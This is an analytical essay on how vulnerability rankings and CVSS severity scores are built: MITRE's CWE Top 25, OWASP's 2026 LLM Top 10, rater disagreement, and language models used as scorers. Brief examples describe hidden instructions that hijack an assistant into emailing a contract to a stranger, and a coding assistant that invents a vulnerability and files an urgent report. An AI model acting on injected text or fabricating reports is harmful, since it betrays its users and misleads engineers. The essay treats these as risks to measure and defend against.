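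This list isn't obviously better. Its last place went to integer underflow, with 18 records. In this flaw, a number falls below the smallest value the program can store and wraps round to a huge one. A developer could reasonably ask why those 18 flaws should matter more than 1,571 cases of cross-site scripting. The double logarithm gives a type with 16 records about half as much credit for frequency as a type with 1,571.

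MITRE's order also has a straightforward justification. Multiplying the number of records by the average score gives about 9,200 for cross-site scripting and 3,500 for SQL injection, so anyone trying to reduce total severity should start with cross-site scripting. But this treats CVSS scores as amounts of harm that can be added, with two flaws at 5 equal to one at 10. One SQL injection that exposes a hospital's patient records could easily do more damage than a hundred minor scripting flaws. Galhardo and colleagues accept that there is no correct answer to check such a formula against. The underlying scores are also often unreliable.

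Another option is to keep the measures separate. *A Suite of Metrics for Calculating the Most Significant Security Relevant Software Flaw Types* (Mell and Gueye, 2020) ranks weaknesses by frequency, ease of exploitation and impact. Its rankings of 36 broad types by frequency and by ease of exploitation differed more than two random orderings typically would, which a combined list hides. A company choosing an automated scanner might want the frequency list, while one deciding which parts of its code to review manually might care more about impact.

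### A weakness that fell when the grouping changed

CWE-269, improper privilege management, covers programs that mishandle what users and processes are allowed to do. It has several subtypes, including CWE-250, in which a program runs with more privileges than it needs. CWE-269 dropped out of the Top 25 in 2025, mostly because of how MITRE counted.

In earlier years, MITRE ranked only the types in a simplified set that the NVD uses, which now has 130 entries. It counted records with more specific labels under the nearest broader type in the set, and excluded them if there was none. In 2025 MITRE instead counted the labels as it received them. CWE-269 dropped out of the Top 25 with 219 records, while its subtype CWE-250 had 88 counted separately. With all its subtypes included, CWE-269 would have had 633, which MITRE says would probably have kept it in the Top 25.

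The new rule also let in four types that MITRE couldn't have ranked before, because it had been counting their records under broader types or leaving them out. These changes in rank between the 2024 and 2025 lists are therefore not good evidence that programmers had become better at handling privileges or worse at something else.

An advantage of MITRE's new rule is that specific labels tell developers more about what to fix. But it lowers the rank of any weakness that the taxonomy divides finely, because the count is split among the subtypes. Counting subtypes towards their parents instead raises the rank of broad classes, which then displace the specific weaknesses that developers can act on. Mell and Gueye found that eight of the top 25 types for 2019 were broad classes, roughly in line with the share of classes among all the types. When they gave every parent credit for all its subtypes,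 the number of classes rose to 16.

Mell and Gueye recommend one ranking for broad types of weakness and another for specific ones, but MITRE still ranks both in a single list. The 2025 list has 15 weaknesses at the base level, five classes, three variants, one pillar and one compound of several weaknesses, so a developer using it is comparing categories of very different breadth.

The rule change also makes trends harder to interpret. Labels that MITRE discourages because they are too vague fell from 10.2% of the Top 25's labels in 2024 to 5.4% in 2025, which MITRE takes as a sign that organisations have become more careful. Some of the fall could come from the new rule, but the share still fell when MITRE applied the old rule to the new data. Publishing the whole ranking under both rules for a year would let readers make the same check for every weakness.

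### Labels that affect the count

Counting rules can also magnify one organisation's labelling habits. One CNA had 1,884 of the records MITRE flagged for checking. It often gave a record the correct specific type and then added the broader parent type. Since MITRE counts every label, these records raised the totals for both. MITRE removed the redundant parent labels by hand, which it says significantly reduced the number of vague labels in the Top 25.

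MITRE flagged 9,468 records, 24% of the total, because their labels were too abstract or didn't match the wording of their descriptions. It emailed the records, with suggestions from a language model, to the 281 CNAs that had issued them. The CNAs corrected or confirmed 2,459. MITRE's staff reviewed some of the others, but the CNAs, which are closest to the products, had not checked about 7,000 of the flagged labels, or 18% of all the records in the ranking.

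Sometimes an analyst can't choose a specific label because none fits. Galhardo and colleagues describe a use-after-free flaw in Rust code that was put in a broad memory category because the specific type didn't quite suit a memory-safe language. One such record doesn't change a ranking, but if many flaws in newer languages had the same problem, they would raise the count for an old, vague category and leave the new pattern unranked.

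### The 2026 OWASP ranking for language models

OWASP has far fewer records to count for language model systems, and it based the first two editions of its LLM Top 10 entirely on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, it also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. According to the security company ReversingLabs, OWASP's team built classifiers to read the records, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Practitioners' votes counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

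| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | None |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | None |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Up 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Down 1 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Down 1 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Up 4 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Up 2 |
| Hidden context exposure (2025: system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 | Down 1 |
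| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Down 1 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Down 5 |

Invicti calls the rise of excessive agency the biggest on the list, but unbounded consumption rose further.

Between the two editions, OWASP held a new vote, added the incidents and redrew several categories, and any of these changes could have caused either rise. Unbounded consumption used to cover mainly attackers overloading a service. It now mainly covers requests that cost an attacker almost nothing and the owner a great deal, including requests that set off long chains of reasoning or tool use. Practitioners may have ranked it higher because such attacks had become more common, because agents had made them more expensive, or because the category now covered something they cared about.

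But a wider category doesn't always rise. OWASP extended improper output handling to cover harmful control codes in a programmer's terminal and software that automatically fetches links from a model's answer, yet the category fell from fifth to last. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, told ReversingLabs that it fell only because the risks above it had become more urgent. He may be right, but the ranking can't confirm it, because improper output handling would also have come last if practitioners had started to worry about it less while the other nine risks stayed as dangerous as before.

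### What a quarter of the weight can do

OWASP's project leaders gave the vote 75% of the weight because they regard the list as a product of consensus and didn't want one noisy year of incidents to overrule it. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it doesn't explain why they chose 75% rather than, say, 60%. The leaders say the 25% given to incidents is enough to move a risk by a tier if the vote and the incidents differ widely.

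The weights also don't determine the order by themselves, because OWASP had to express votes and incidents in comparable units. Suppose it had simply averaged positions. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have been outside the top ten on incidents, so at best it would average

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5.$$

Invicti reports that the vote and the incidents matched fully on sensitive information disclosure. If that means it came second in both, its average position of 2 would have put it ahead of prompt injection. Since prompt injection stayed first, OWASP probably used something more detailed than positions, such as each risk's share of the votes and incidents.

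With both measures on the same scale, prompt injection ranks above disclosure as long as its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in incidents. If the two measures had equal weight, its lead would have to exceed the whole deficit. OWASP could show how much prompt injection's first place depends on the weights by publishing the ranking under several sets of them.

OWASP handles this kind of disagreement more openly in its list for web applications, which reserves two places for risks that practitioners choose in a survey. Under that rule, prompt injection would have needed one of those two places, and readers would have known why it was there. The blended ranking allows more compromise, but its final order doesn't show whether a risk was in the middle of both sources' rankings or near the top of one and the bottom of the other.

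Misinformation is the clearest case of such a compromise. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, and it finished seventh. Practitioners may have ranked it low because security specialists think mostly about attackers, and a model can give false information without one. In an example from Invicti, a programming assistant invents a vulnerability and files an urgent report, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

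The sources of the incidents may also explain some of the gap. A database of AI harms would readily include a chatbot that gave a customer false information, but a vulnerability database usually wouldn't. The more records OWASP took from the harm database, the higher misinformation was likely to rank. A raw count also gives the engineer's wasted afternoon the same weight as the theft of a customer database. The right rank for misinformation could therefore be much higher than the one practitioners gave it, but lower than its rank in the incident data.

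Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, which backs the project, said in OWASP's announcement that the vote and the incidents agreed most clearly on excessive agency. That agreement would be stronger evidence if the two sources were independent, but they may not be, since practitioners read about the same public incidents that OWASP counted. Many of the people who interpret the results also have a commercial interest in them. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems…*, points out that Steve Wilson, who co-led the list, is also chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam.

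The order matters less to anyone who follows the project leaders' main advice for all ten risks, which is to limit the damage a manipulated model can do. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login and permission software, told ReversingLabs that a developer working from the list should spend less on protecting the model's inputs and more on restricting what it can access. That would put most of the money into remedies for excessive agency, the third-ranked risk. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that excessive agency belongs so high, because an AI system with fewer powers is less able to find and repair its own security gaps. More incident records wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about the remedy.

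### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

Prompt injection has a low count in the incident data. OWASP's explanation, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." On this account, the count is low because companies spend money on defence, and the danger is as great as practitioners think. Invicti repeats the explanation as though it were established.

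Defence can reduce a count, as happened with cross-site request forgery. OWASP dropped that category from its web list when it became rare, but it does not treat prompt injection's low count as a reason to rank it lower. The difference may be justified, since programming frameworks block request forgery automatically and nothing does the same for prompt injection. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that a model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so each safeguard only makes an attack less likely.

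But OWASP's explanation is harder to accept because there is no reliable defence against prompt injection. Wilson says attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June. If attackers are improving faster than defences, we would expect the number of incidents to be high or at least rising.

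OWASP could reply that the effective defences are outside the model. An attacker may hijack an assistant that cannot send mail, and then nothing happens that anyone would record. But if most companies had restricted their assistants this way, excessive agency should also have been rare in the incident data, and it was common. The reply could still be right, because an agent with too much power can delete files by mistake without any attacker, and some of the incidents may have happened that way.

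Other well-defended risks still appear often in the records. Companies also spend heavily on preventing leaks of confidential data, yet sensitive information disclosure ranks high in the same incident records. In ordinary software, cross-site scripting still has more CVE records than any other weakness, despite good defences. OWASP would need to explain why defensive effort keeps prompt injection incidents out of the databases but not these.

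There are at least three other possible explanations. The first is that the threat is low. Researchers can easily demonstrate prompt injection, which may be why practitioners vote for it, but criminals may find it simpler to use stolen passwords. Unit 42 has seen hidden instructions on live web pages, so some people are trying it, but we can't tell from this how many succeed.

Under-reporting is another possibility. The office worker whose assistant emailed a contract to a stranger might never find out, and if she did, her employer would have little reason to publicise it. New laws may help only a little. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. As Constantin notes, the law applies to products, not to how a customer sets up an agent, so an assistant given too many permissions by a customer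 could fall outside it.

Finally, the databases and categories may be unsuited to prompt injection. CVE records normally describe defects that can be patched, and a model's tendency to follow instructions in a document isn't that kind of defect. Even when a record exists, it may be under another heading, as a record of the stolen contract might be. If the classifiers chose one category for each incident, they could easily have classified it by its visible result, a leak, rather than by the hidden text that caused the leak. Prompt injection would then have a low count partly because its incidents were counted under disclosure and excessive agency.

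These explanations predict different things outside the public databases:

| Explanation | Attempted attacks | Successful attacks in companies' private records | Public records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defence | Many | Few, and mainly at companies with weak defences | Few, because few attacks succeed |
| Low threat | Few | Few, even at companies with weak defences | Few, because few people attack |
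| Under-reporting | Many | Many | Few, because victims don't notice or don't tell |
| Unsuitable databases or categories | Many | Many | Missing, or under other risks |

The most useful missing figure is the number of attempts. Companies that run models could report how many injections they detect per million requests and how many of those get through. Detection logs omit unnoticed attacks, so researchers would also need to put deliberately unprotected assistants online and count how often real attackers hijack them. If attackers often hijacked unprotected assistants but rarely hijacked protected ones, that would support OWASP's explanation. If hardly anyone attacked the unprotected ones either, the threat would look low.

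Researchers could estimate under-reporting by comparing two lists of incidents that different people compiled. If the lists contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ incidents, with $m$ in common, and an incident's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other, the total number is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose an insurer knew of 60 injection incidents and the public databases had 50, with five on both lists. The estimated total would be 600, so the public databases would contain one in 12. If 40 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 75. Famous incidents tend to reach every list, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

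OWASP could test for misplaced incidents by drawing a few hundred of the 6,639 existing records and asking reviewers to note every category that applies and how each incident began. Its own guidance describes prompt injection as a common trigger of excessive agency, so some injection cases are probably recorded under other categories. If reviewers found injection behind a large share of the leaks and harmful actions, it would belong much higher in the incident ranking, and OWASP would have less need to explain the low count by strong defences. If they found very few such cases, misplaced records would explain little of the low count, and OWASP would need figures on attempted attacks to support its explanation.

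## Whether severity scores agree and whether incentives bend them

MITRE takes CVSS scores as given when it compiles its Top 25, and so do many companies when they decide what to fix. A fixed formula calculates each score from a person's judgements about a flaw, so two people's scores for the same flaw can differ only if their judgements do. Their judgements may differ, especially if one of them would benefit from a higher or lower score.

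### Two scores for one bug in curl

curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, and many other products include its code. If a transfer fails, curl can wait for as many seconds as the user chooses and then try again. In 2019 its developers fixed a bug in this feature: if someone asked for an absurdly long wait, the number overflowed and curl could retry much too soon. Four years later they learned that somebody had obtained a CVE identifier for the bug, CVE-2020-19909, and that the NVD had scored it 9.8 out of 10.

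Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, objected, and the NVD revised the score to 3.3. He published both sets of judgements in *Bogus CVE follow-ups*. The table lists them with the weight CVSS 3.1 gives each one.

| Judgement | First answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker must be | Anywhere on the network (0.85) | On the machine itself (0.55) |
| How complex the attack is | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
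| What privileges the attacker needs | None (0.85) | An ordinary user's (0.62) |
| Whether another person must do something | No (0.85) | No (0.85) |
| Scope: whether the damage spreads beyond what the flawed software controls | No | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | High (0.56) | None (0) |
| Loss of integrity | High (0.56) | None (0) |
| Loss of availability | High (0.56) | Low (0.22) |
| **Score** | **9.8** | **3.3** |

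In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, the score is the sum of two parts. Impact depends on the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability ($c$, $i$ and $a$):

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times \big[1-(1-c)(1-i)(1-a)\big].$$

Exploitability is 8.22 times the product of the first four weights in the table. The formula adds the two parts, caps the total at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. For the first set of answers, this gives

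$$6.42\,(1-0.44^3) + 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 = 5.873 + 3.887 = 9.760,$$

which rounds up to 9.8. For the revised answers, it gives

$$6.42 \times 0.22 + 8.22 \times 0.55 \times 0.77 \times 0.62 \times 0.85 = 1.412 + 1.835 = 3.247,$$

which rounds up to 3.3. If an analyst decides that the damage does spread beyond what the flawed software controls, CVSS uses a second version of the formula. It multiplies the total by 1.08, and if $b$ is the expression in square brackets above, it calculates impact as $7.52(b-0.029) - 3.25(b-0.02)^{15}$.

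The NVD changed five of its eight answers about curl. The three changes about damage mattered most. They alone would have lowered the score to 5.3, while the two about the attacker's position and privileges would have lowered it only to 7.8, which is still high.

The formula also produces a high score for a single serious loss. If the NVD had accepted that the bug neither exposed nor altered data, but still believed that an attacker could shut curl down completely, the score would have been 7.5. An analyst can therefore correct two of the three damage judgements and still give the flaw a score that marks it as urgent.

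The NVD told Stenberg that it had very little information about the bug and that its policy in such cases is to "represent the worst-case scenario", which he called "panic by default". The policy has a reasonable purpose, because companies may leave an underrated flaw unpatched, while an overrated one mostly wastes their time. But a buyer sees the same 9.8 whether analysts understood the flaw well or knew almost nothing about it.

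Even the lower score is open to dispute. The NVD based it partly on Reddit discussions in which, as far as Stenberg knew, no core curl developer had taken part. He didn't check the new figures closely because he thought the bug was not a security problem and should score 0. MITRE refused his request to withdraw the record, arguing that an integer overflow was a valid weakness and that retrying too often could deny service to others. Stenberg replied that if this counted as an attack, so would loading a page in any browser.

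### A defence of the formula

Critics have long complained that the numbers in CVSS are unexplained. The specification gives no reason for assigning 0.62 to needing an ordinary user's privileges, or for raising one term to the fifteenth power. The numbers come from curve fitting. The committee that maintains CVSS assigned severity levels to a set of real vulnerabilities, then hired mathematicians to find an equation to reproduce those levels. The equation they found didn't fit the levels perfectly.

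In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) tested how well the equation's scores match expert opinion. They took the 66 combinations of answers that covered 90% of the NVD's records and showed them in pairs to 12 members of the committee. Without referring to the official scores, each expert said which combination was worse and whether it was much worse, which took 3.5 hours on average. The researchers merged the 12 orderings by a voting procedure, then looked for the set of scores that fit the merged ordering while staying as close as possible to CVSS.

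The CVSS scores differed from the scores from the experts' ordering by 0.13 points on average and by at most 0.40. Only one of the 66 combinations fell in a different severity band, with 6.8 (medium) from CVSS and 7.2 (high) from the experts' ordering. The formula puts common kinds of flaw in an order that its maintainers accept, even though it may look strange.

The researchers chose the closest set of scores that fitted the ordering, so they tested whether CVSS ranks flaws correctly but hardly tested whether the distances between scores mean anything. Mell and colleagues consider the formula's unexplained arithmetic acceptable if people use the scores only for ranking. MITRE's Top 25 formula averages the scores, which assumes that the distances between them are meaningful.

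The experts also disagreed with one another. Any two of them gave different answers for an average of 22.5% of the pairs, and ranked the two combinations in opposite orders for 14.4%. One expert, who had finished unusually fast, repeated the exercise and changed 27.9% of the answers. Voting reduced the effect of these differences, but 12 people rarely score the same vulnerability in practice.

More importantly, the experts were given the eight judgements instead of making them themselves. The formula worked correctly both times the NVD's analysts scored the curl bug, and the 6.5-point difference came entirely from the judgements they entered.

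### How consistently people score

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to each score four real flaws from short descriptions. The researchers focused on three judgements that experienced users said cause arguments. For most of the flaws, the researchers could derive a correct answer from the official CVSS examples.

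| Flaw | Judgement | Official answer | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious web page attacks Chrome | Attacker's position | Network | About 70% |
| Malicious PDF attacks Adobe Acrobat | Attacker's position | On the machine | About 60% |
| Interception of network traffic | Attacker's position | Network | About 60% |
| Reflected cross-site scripting | Must another person act? | Yes | 76% |
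| Stored cross-site scripting | Must another person act? | Yes | 58% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | Does the damage spread? | Yes | About 40% |
| SQL injection | Does the damage spread? | No | About 60% |

In reflected cross-site scripting, the victim must follow a link the attacker prepared. In stored cross-site scripting, the attacker's script is already on the website and runs for everyone who visits the page. The official guidance counts that visit as an action by the victim, but many participants didn't. When asked whether the damage could spread, about 60% of participants answered "no" for every flaw they saw, regardless of the right answer. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

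These disagreements can change a flaw's severity band. One example is a cross-site scripting flaw that anyone can attack over the network without an account, with low complexity, a low loss of confidentiality and integrity, and no loss of availability. If the victim must act and the damage doesn't spread, the formula gives 5.4. If the victim needn't act and the damage does spread, it gives 7.2. The official answers give 6.1. A company that fixes everything at 7 or above would treat the flaw as urgent or routine depending on who scored it. The dispute about Chrome matters less because, for a typical flaw of that kind, the two answers give 7.8 and 8.8, which are both in the high band.

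Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their original flaws again. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% of them put at least one flaw in a different severity band. That is a share of people. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed band, 27 of them upwards and 24 downwards. If each rating has a 43% chance of changing, the share of people who change at least one of two is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{67}{118}\right)^2 \approx 0.68,$$

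so the headline figure is about what one would expect if nearly everyone is somewhat inconsistent. There is no need to suppose a careless majority and a careful minority. Two of the four repeated flaws were minor lapses in good practice that some participants didn't consider vulnerabilities. Without those two, the share of ratings that changed is almost the same, at 42%.

Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to how well people scored. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. The guidance on hard cases is spread over three documents, so better instructions might resolve some of the disagreement with fairly little effort.

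The survey probably overstates how much published scores vary. The researchers deliberately picked contentious judgements, and for the follow-up they mostly chose flaws that people had scored less consistently the first time. Participants also worked alone, whereas 55% said colleagues always or often review their scores at work. Most participants already knew that scores vary between raters, and a large majority still found CVSS useful.

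### Where vendors and the NVD disagree

Published scores often disagree too. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, collected 44,180 CVE records that both the NVD and a CNA had scored by January 2025. The two scores differed in 26,931 (61%) of the 43,997 records in their statistical analysis. For 73% of the CNAs, the median record differed from the NVD's on at least one of the eight judgements.

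The rate of disagreement varies widely between pairs of scorers. Oracle and the NVD agreed on almost everything in 335 records. In 957 of 2,132 records, the NVD and Wordfence, which secures WordPress sites, disagreed on whether an attack requires another person to act. The NVD and the vulnerability database VulDB disagreed on confidentiality in 3,896 of 4,742 records. Gaps this large and specific look more like different scoring rules than random error. Agreement is harder to interpret, since an analyst who scores second may have seen the first score.

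The researchers showed their results to the NVD, six CNAs and seven other CVSS experts, and sorted the explanations they received into eight causes. Several involved missing information. A CVE record often has only a short description, while the CNA may know exactly how an attack works. An NVD analyst who has to guess will assume the worst. Some CNAs publish reasons for unusual answers but not for ordinary ones. Other causes were mistakes in submitting the record, different weakness types assigned to the same flaw, and ambiguity in CVSS itself.

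Sometimes two different scores for the same flaw are both right. A Linux distribution may turn on a protection such as SELinux by default, which makes a flaw harder to exploit there than in the original software. Its maintainers can honestly publish a lower score. One record may also cover two ways to attack, one difficult and one easy but less damaging. CVSS requires a single set of answers, and scorers differ on which attack to score. Forcing scores to agree in these cases would remove information that a buyer could use.

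In one example, Zhang and colleagues asked two analysts who had carried out a real attack to score the flaw behind it, CVE-2019-5736. The flaw lets someone inside a container (a walled-off part of a machine) take over the machine itself. The NVD and the Linux company Canonical rated the attack simple, while Red Hat and SUSE rated it complex. The analysts also rated it simple, but they said it needed administrator privileges inside the container, which none of the four sources had recorded. The formula gives scores from 7.5 to 8.6 for the five sets of answers. These all fall in the "high" severity band, so the disagreement would hardly affect a team that sorts flaws by band.

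CNAs also score apparently identical flaws differently. Of Microsoft's 159 groups of records with the same description, weakness type and product, 75 contained more than one set of answers. The NVD was only a little more consistent on the same test, with 62 such groups. Microsoft writes many descriptions from templates, so some of these flaws probably differed in ways that nobody wrote down.

None of the eight causes is score gaming, but the researchers identified them largely by asking the scorers, and a company that had understated the severity of its own flaws would be unlikely to admit it.

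### Evidence of gaming

No published study seems to have found direct evidence of gaming, meaning evidence that someone chose an answer because of what they would gain from the score. Such evidence could be an internal message, an admission, or a shift in scores when only the reward had changed. The closest case is a participant in a study by Wunder and colleagues who admitted "arbitrarily selecting Physical attack vector" to force a low score. This shows how easily a scorer can work backwards from a number, but it wasn't gaming, because the participant had nothing to gain and wanted a score that seemed fair for a minor problem.

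What researchers have found are motives, and patterns that gaming could explain but that other things could explain as well.

Vendors might want low scores for their own products, which would lead them to score below the NVD. Zhang and colleagues report that vendors score about 1.2 points higher than the NVD when the two disagree, but their own regression implies that vendors score lower. It predicts the CNA's score minus the NVD's for records on which they differ, with a constant of −1.477 and an additional 1.187 if the CNA is a vendor. The 1.187 is the difference between vendors and other CNAs. Adding the constant gives the difference between vendors and the NVD, which is −0.29.

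| Type of CNA | Coefficient | Predicted difference from the NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency response team | +1.221 | −0.26 |
| Vendor | +1.187 | −0.29 |
| Hosted service | +0.445 | −1.03 |
| Open-source project | +0.091 | −1.39 |
| Bug bounty platform | +0.055 | −1.42 |
| Security researcher | −1.108 | −2.59 |

These predictions apply to a CNA of only one type when the NVD scored first, and they omit a tiny adjustment for description length. Many CNAs belong to several types, so a vendor that also runs an emergency response team could score above the NVD. The regression explains only about 12% of the variation. Still, an ordinary vendor seems to score roughly level with the NVD or slightly below it. All six types are predicted to score below the NVD, which fits an earlier study of ten CNAs that concluded the NVD generally scores higher. Zhang and colleagues call that conclusion misleading.

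The small gap between vendor and NVD scores is at best weak evidence of gaming. The NVD assumes the worst when information is missing, so an honest vendor that knows its own product would often score lower. Vendors' scores are also closer to the NVD's than researchers' scores are, although researchers have no product to protect. A few companies could still be understating their scores without it showing in the average.

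### Bounties and thresholds

Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, create the opposite motive, because a hunter whose payment depends on severity has a reason to describe a flaw as worse than it is. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), hunters ranked the table that links severity to payment among the important considerations when choosing a programme, and nine of those interviewed argued that payment should depend on severity.

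Whether people who report flaws gain by exaggerating severity depends on who sets the severity and the reward. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) reports that Google's own engineers assess severity and its reviewers set the reward, which they can reduce for a poor report or a flaw that is hard to exploit. A company that makes these decisions itself has a reason to understate severity, because it would pay less. Intigriti, a bounty platform that bases severity on the CVSS calculator, limits this by letting companies lower a flaw's severity by at most one category for business reasons, though they can raise it to any category. The rule shows that Intigriti saw a need to restrict downgrades, but not how often companies would have abused them.

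In some programmes, raising a CVSS score may not raise the payment. *On the Disconnect between CVSS Scores and Vulnerability Bounties* compared scores with bounties for 851 vulnerabilities in 28 products and found that the two didn't correspond as one would expect. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) gives preliminary evidence that reviewers can also reach different outcomes on nearly identical reports, and that reporters with better reputations do slightly better. A reporter with a good reputation might therefore be paid more for the same flaw without exaggerating its severity.

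Zhang and colleagues found that bounty platforms were especially likely to differ from the NVD in rating how much a flaw harms integrity and availability. They suggest bounties as "one plausible explanation", since hunters may stress these harms to earn more. But that analysis measures only whether the ratings differ, not which is higher. If hunters' exaggeration were affecting the scores, we would expect the platforms' overall scores to be higher than the NVD's, and in the regression they are lower. The data include only four such platforms, so the explanation remains possible but has little support so far.

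Scores near thresholds should provide a better test of whether incentives distort scoring. When a high enough score triggers a deadline, scorers who would have to meet it should bunch their scores just below the triggering level. Scores should also bunch just above any level at which payments rise. Nobody seems to have published a study that looks for either pattern in CVSS scores.

A simple count of scores would be misleading, because the formula produces clusters by itself. In January 2021 the NVD had 73,446 records scored with CVSS 3.1. According to Mell and colleagues' list of the most frequent combinations of metric values, nearly 10,000 records had the combination that gives 9.8, and more than 7,700 had one of three that give 8.8. The NVD's own analysts, who had no product to protect, produced this suspicious-looking cluster just below the critical level of 9.

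A researcher could avoid this problem by studying flaws on which the vendor and the NVD differ in a single answer. The vendor's lower answer sometimes moves the score across a threshold and sometimes changes it by a similar amount without crossing one. If vendors chose the lower answer much more often when it crossed a threshold, that would be hard to explain without incentives. CISA's rules are not an ideal setting for this test because its severity deadlines applied to federal agencies and affected the vendors who chose the scores only through their customers.

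### Language models as scorers

Bounty platforms receive reports faster than people can assess them, so companies are considering using language models to do it. A model has no financial stake in the scores, but text written by someone who does could still skew its assessments.

*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a bounty platform for AI software. For each report, the vendor and the researcher who found the flaw had agreed on a full set of CVSS answers. The study used up to four prompting methods per model, for 30 combinations of model and method. The best combination put 49.58% of the reports in the right severity band, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.17%. The margin of error is about six percentage points either way.

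Most of the errors were overestimates. Every combination scored at least 45% of the reports too high, and one did so for 91%. At least one combination erred almost equally in both directions, scoring 47.9% of the reports too low. Low-severity flaws were the hardest to score correctly. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. Feng and colleagues point out that one plausible attack is enough for a high score, whereas a low score requires confidence that nothing worse is possible, which a report seldom establishes.

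The researchers examined four reports to see how the models went wrong. One described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files and mentioned what the attacker might do next. The agreed rating for confidentiality was "none", because the flaw itself disclosed nothing, but every model that gave a usable answer rated it "high". Models also treated severe damage as a sign that it had spread beyond the flawed software. When a report left something out, the models tended to score it as the worst case.

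That last habit is only partly the models' mistake. Feng and colleagues consider it contrary to the CVSS specification, but it is also the NVD's stated policy and the reason for curl's 9.8, so a model trained on the NVD's scores would learn it. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem when they rebuilt an older scoring model and tested it on each CNA's records separately. Its accuracy at predicting whether an attack requires another person to act fell by about 40% on Wordfence's records, so it had evidently learned one organisation's conventions.

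The 49.58% figure is weak evidence of what models can do now. The eight models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and several small models, and the newest, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025. The team tried two newer Claude models on only four reports. The stronger one, which had a calculator and the CVSS specification, made none of the arithmetic errors that some older models had made. But it inferred too much from a report about a website that let users change their email address without a password. It scored the flaw 6.1 on the reasoning that an attacker could then take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed. When the team rewrote the report to separate what the reporter had claimed from what the test had shown, the model scored it 4.2.

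The agreed score on Huntr was 8.1 and the NVD's was 3.5, and it is hard to say which was better. The two sources disagreed on three of the four reports, though not always in the same direction. No model could match both where they differ, and nobody knows how often a second human expert would have matched the 240 agreed scores. When participants in Wunder and colleagues' study rated the same flaws again, they chose a different severity band 43% of the time, though the researchers had picked those flaws for being difficult.

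Automation would also make it easier for a dishonest hunter to exaggerate if the model takes phrases like "could lead to remote code execution" literally. A human reviewer can ask questions and test the flaw. Feng and colleagues' structured form makes such claims easier to spot, but they concede that it also shows hunters exactly where to exaggerate. A sensible precaution is to have the model supply the eight answers with evidence for each, have ordinary software calculate the score, and have a person review any high score that depends on a speculative chain of events.

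### NIST stops giving a second score

NIST stopped routinely rescoring records that a CNA had already scored, to avoid duplicating work as submissions grew. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Anyone can still email NIST to request a separate score for a particular flaw.

Some scores may improve as a result. Stenberg had already begun to make curl a CNA, partly to combat inflated severity levels, and a project that scores its own flaws no longer has to correct a government analyst who knows less about the code. But the same change makes it harder to notice when a vendor scores its own product too low. The NVD's score was often no better than the vendor's, but when the two differed, as they did in 61% of the records Zhang and colleagues analysed, a buyer could see that the score needed checking,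 whereas a buyer who sees only one score has no particular reason to email NIST about it.

The loss may even look like better agreement. Zhang and colleagues report that after January 2025, the share of CNAs whose median record differed from the NVD's fell from 48% to 16%. Both figures count a record as agreement if the NVD gave no score of its own. Without that rule, the earlier figure was 73%. Better descriptions may explain some of the fall, but disagreement would also have fallen if the NVD had scored fewer records. Under the April policy, disagreement measured this way could fall almost to zero even as the scores got worse.

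NIST could keep much of the check with little work by having analysts score a random sample of a few hundred CNA-scored records each quarter without seeing the CNA's scores. The sample would also help test whether vendors understate the severity of their own flaws. Before April, a vendor that did so could expect the NVD to publish a higher score beside its own, and now it usually can't. If that prospect had been deterring vendors, their scores should start to fall relative to the analysts' scores, while scores from CNAs with no product to protect should show no such change.

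## Scoring the severity of language model failures

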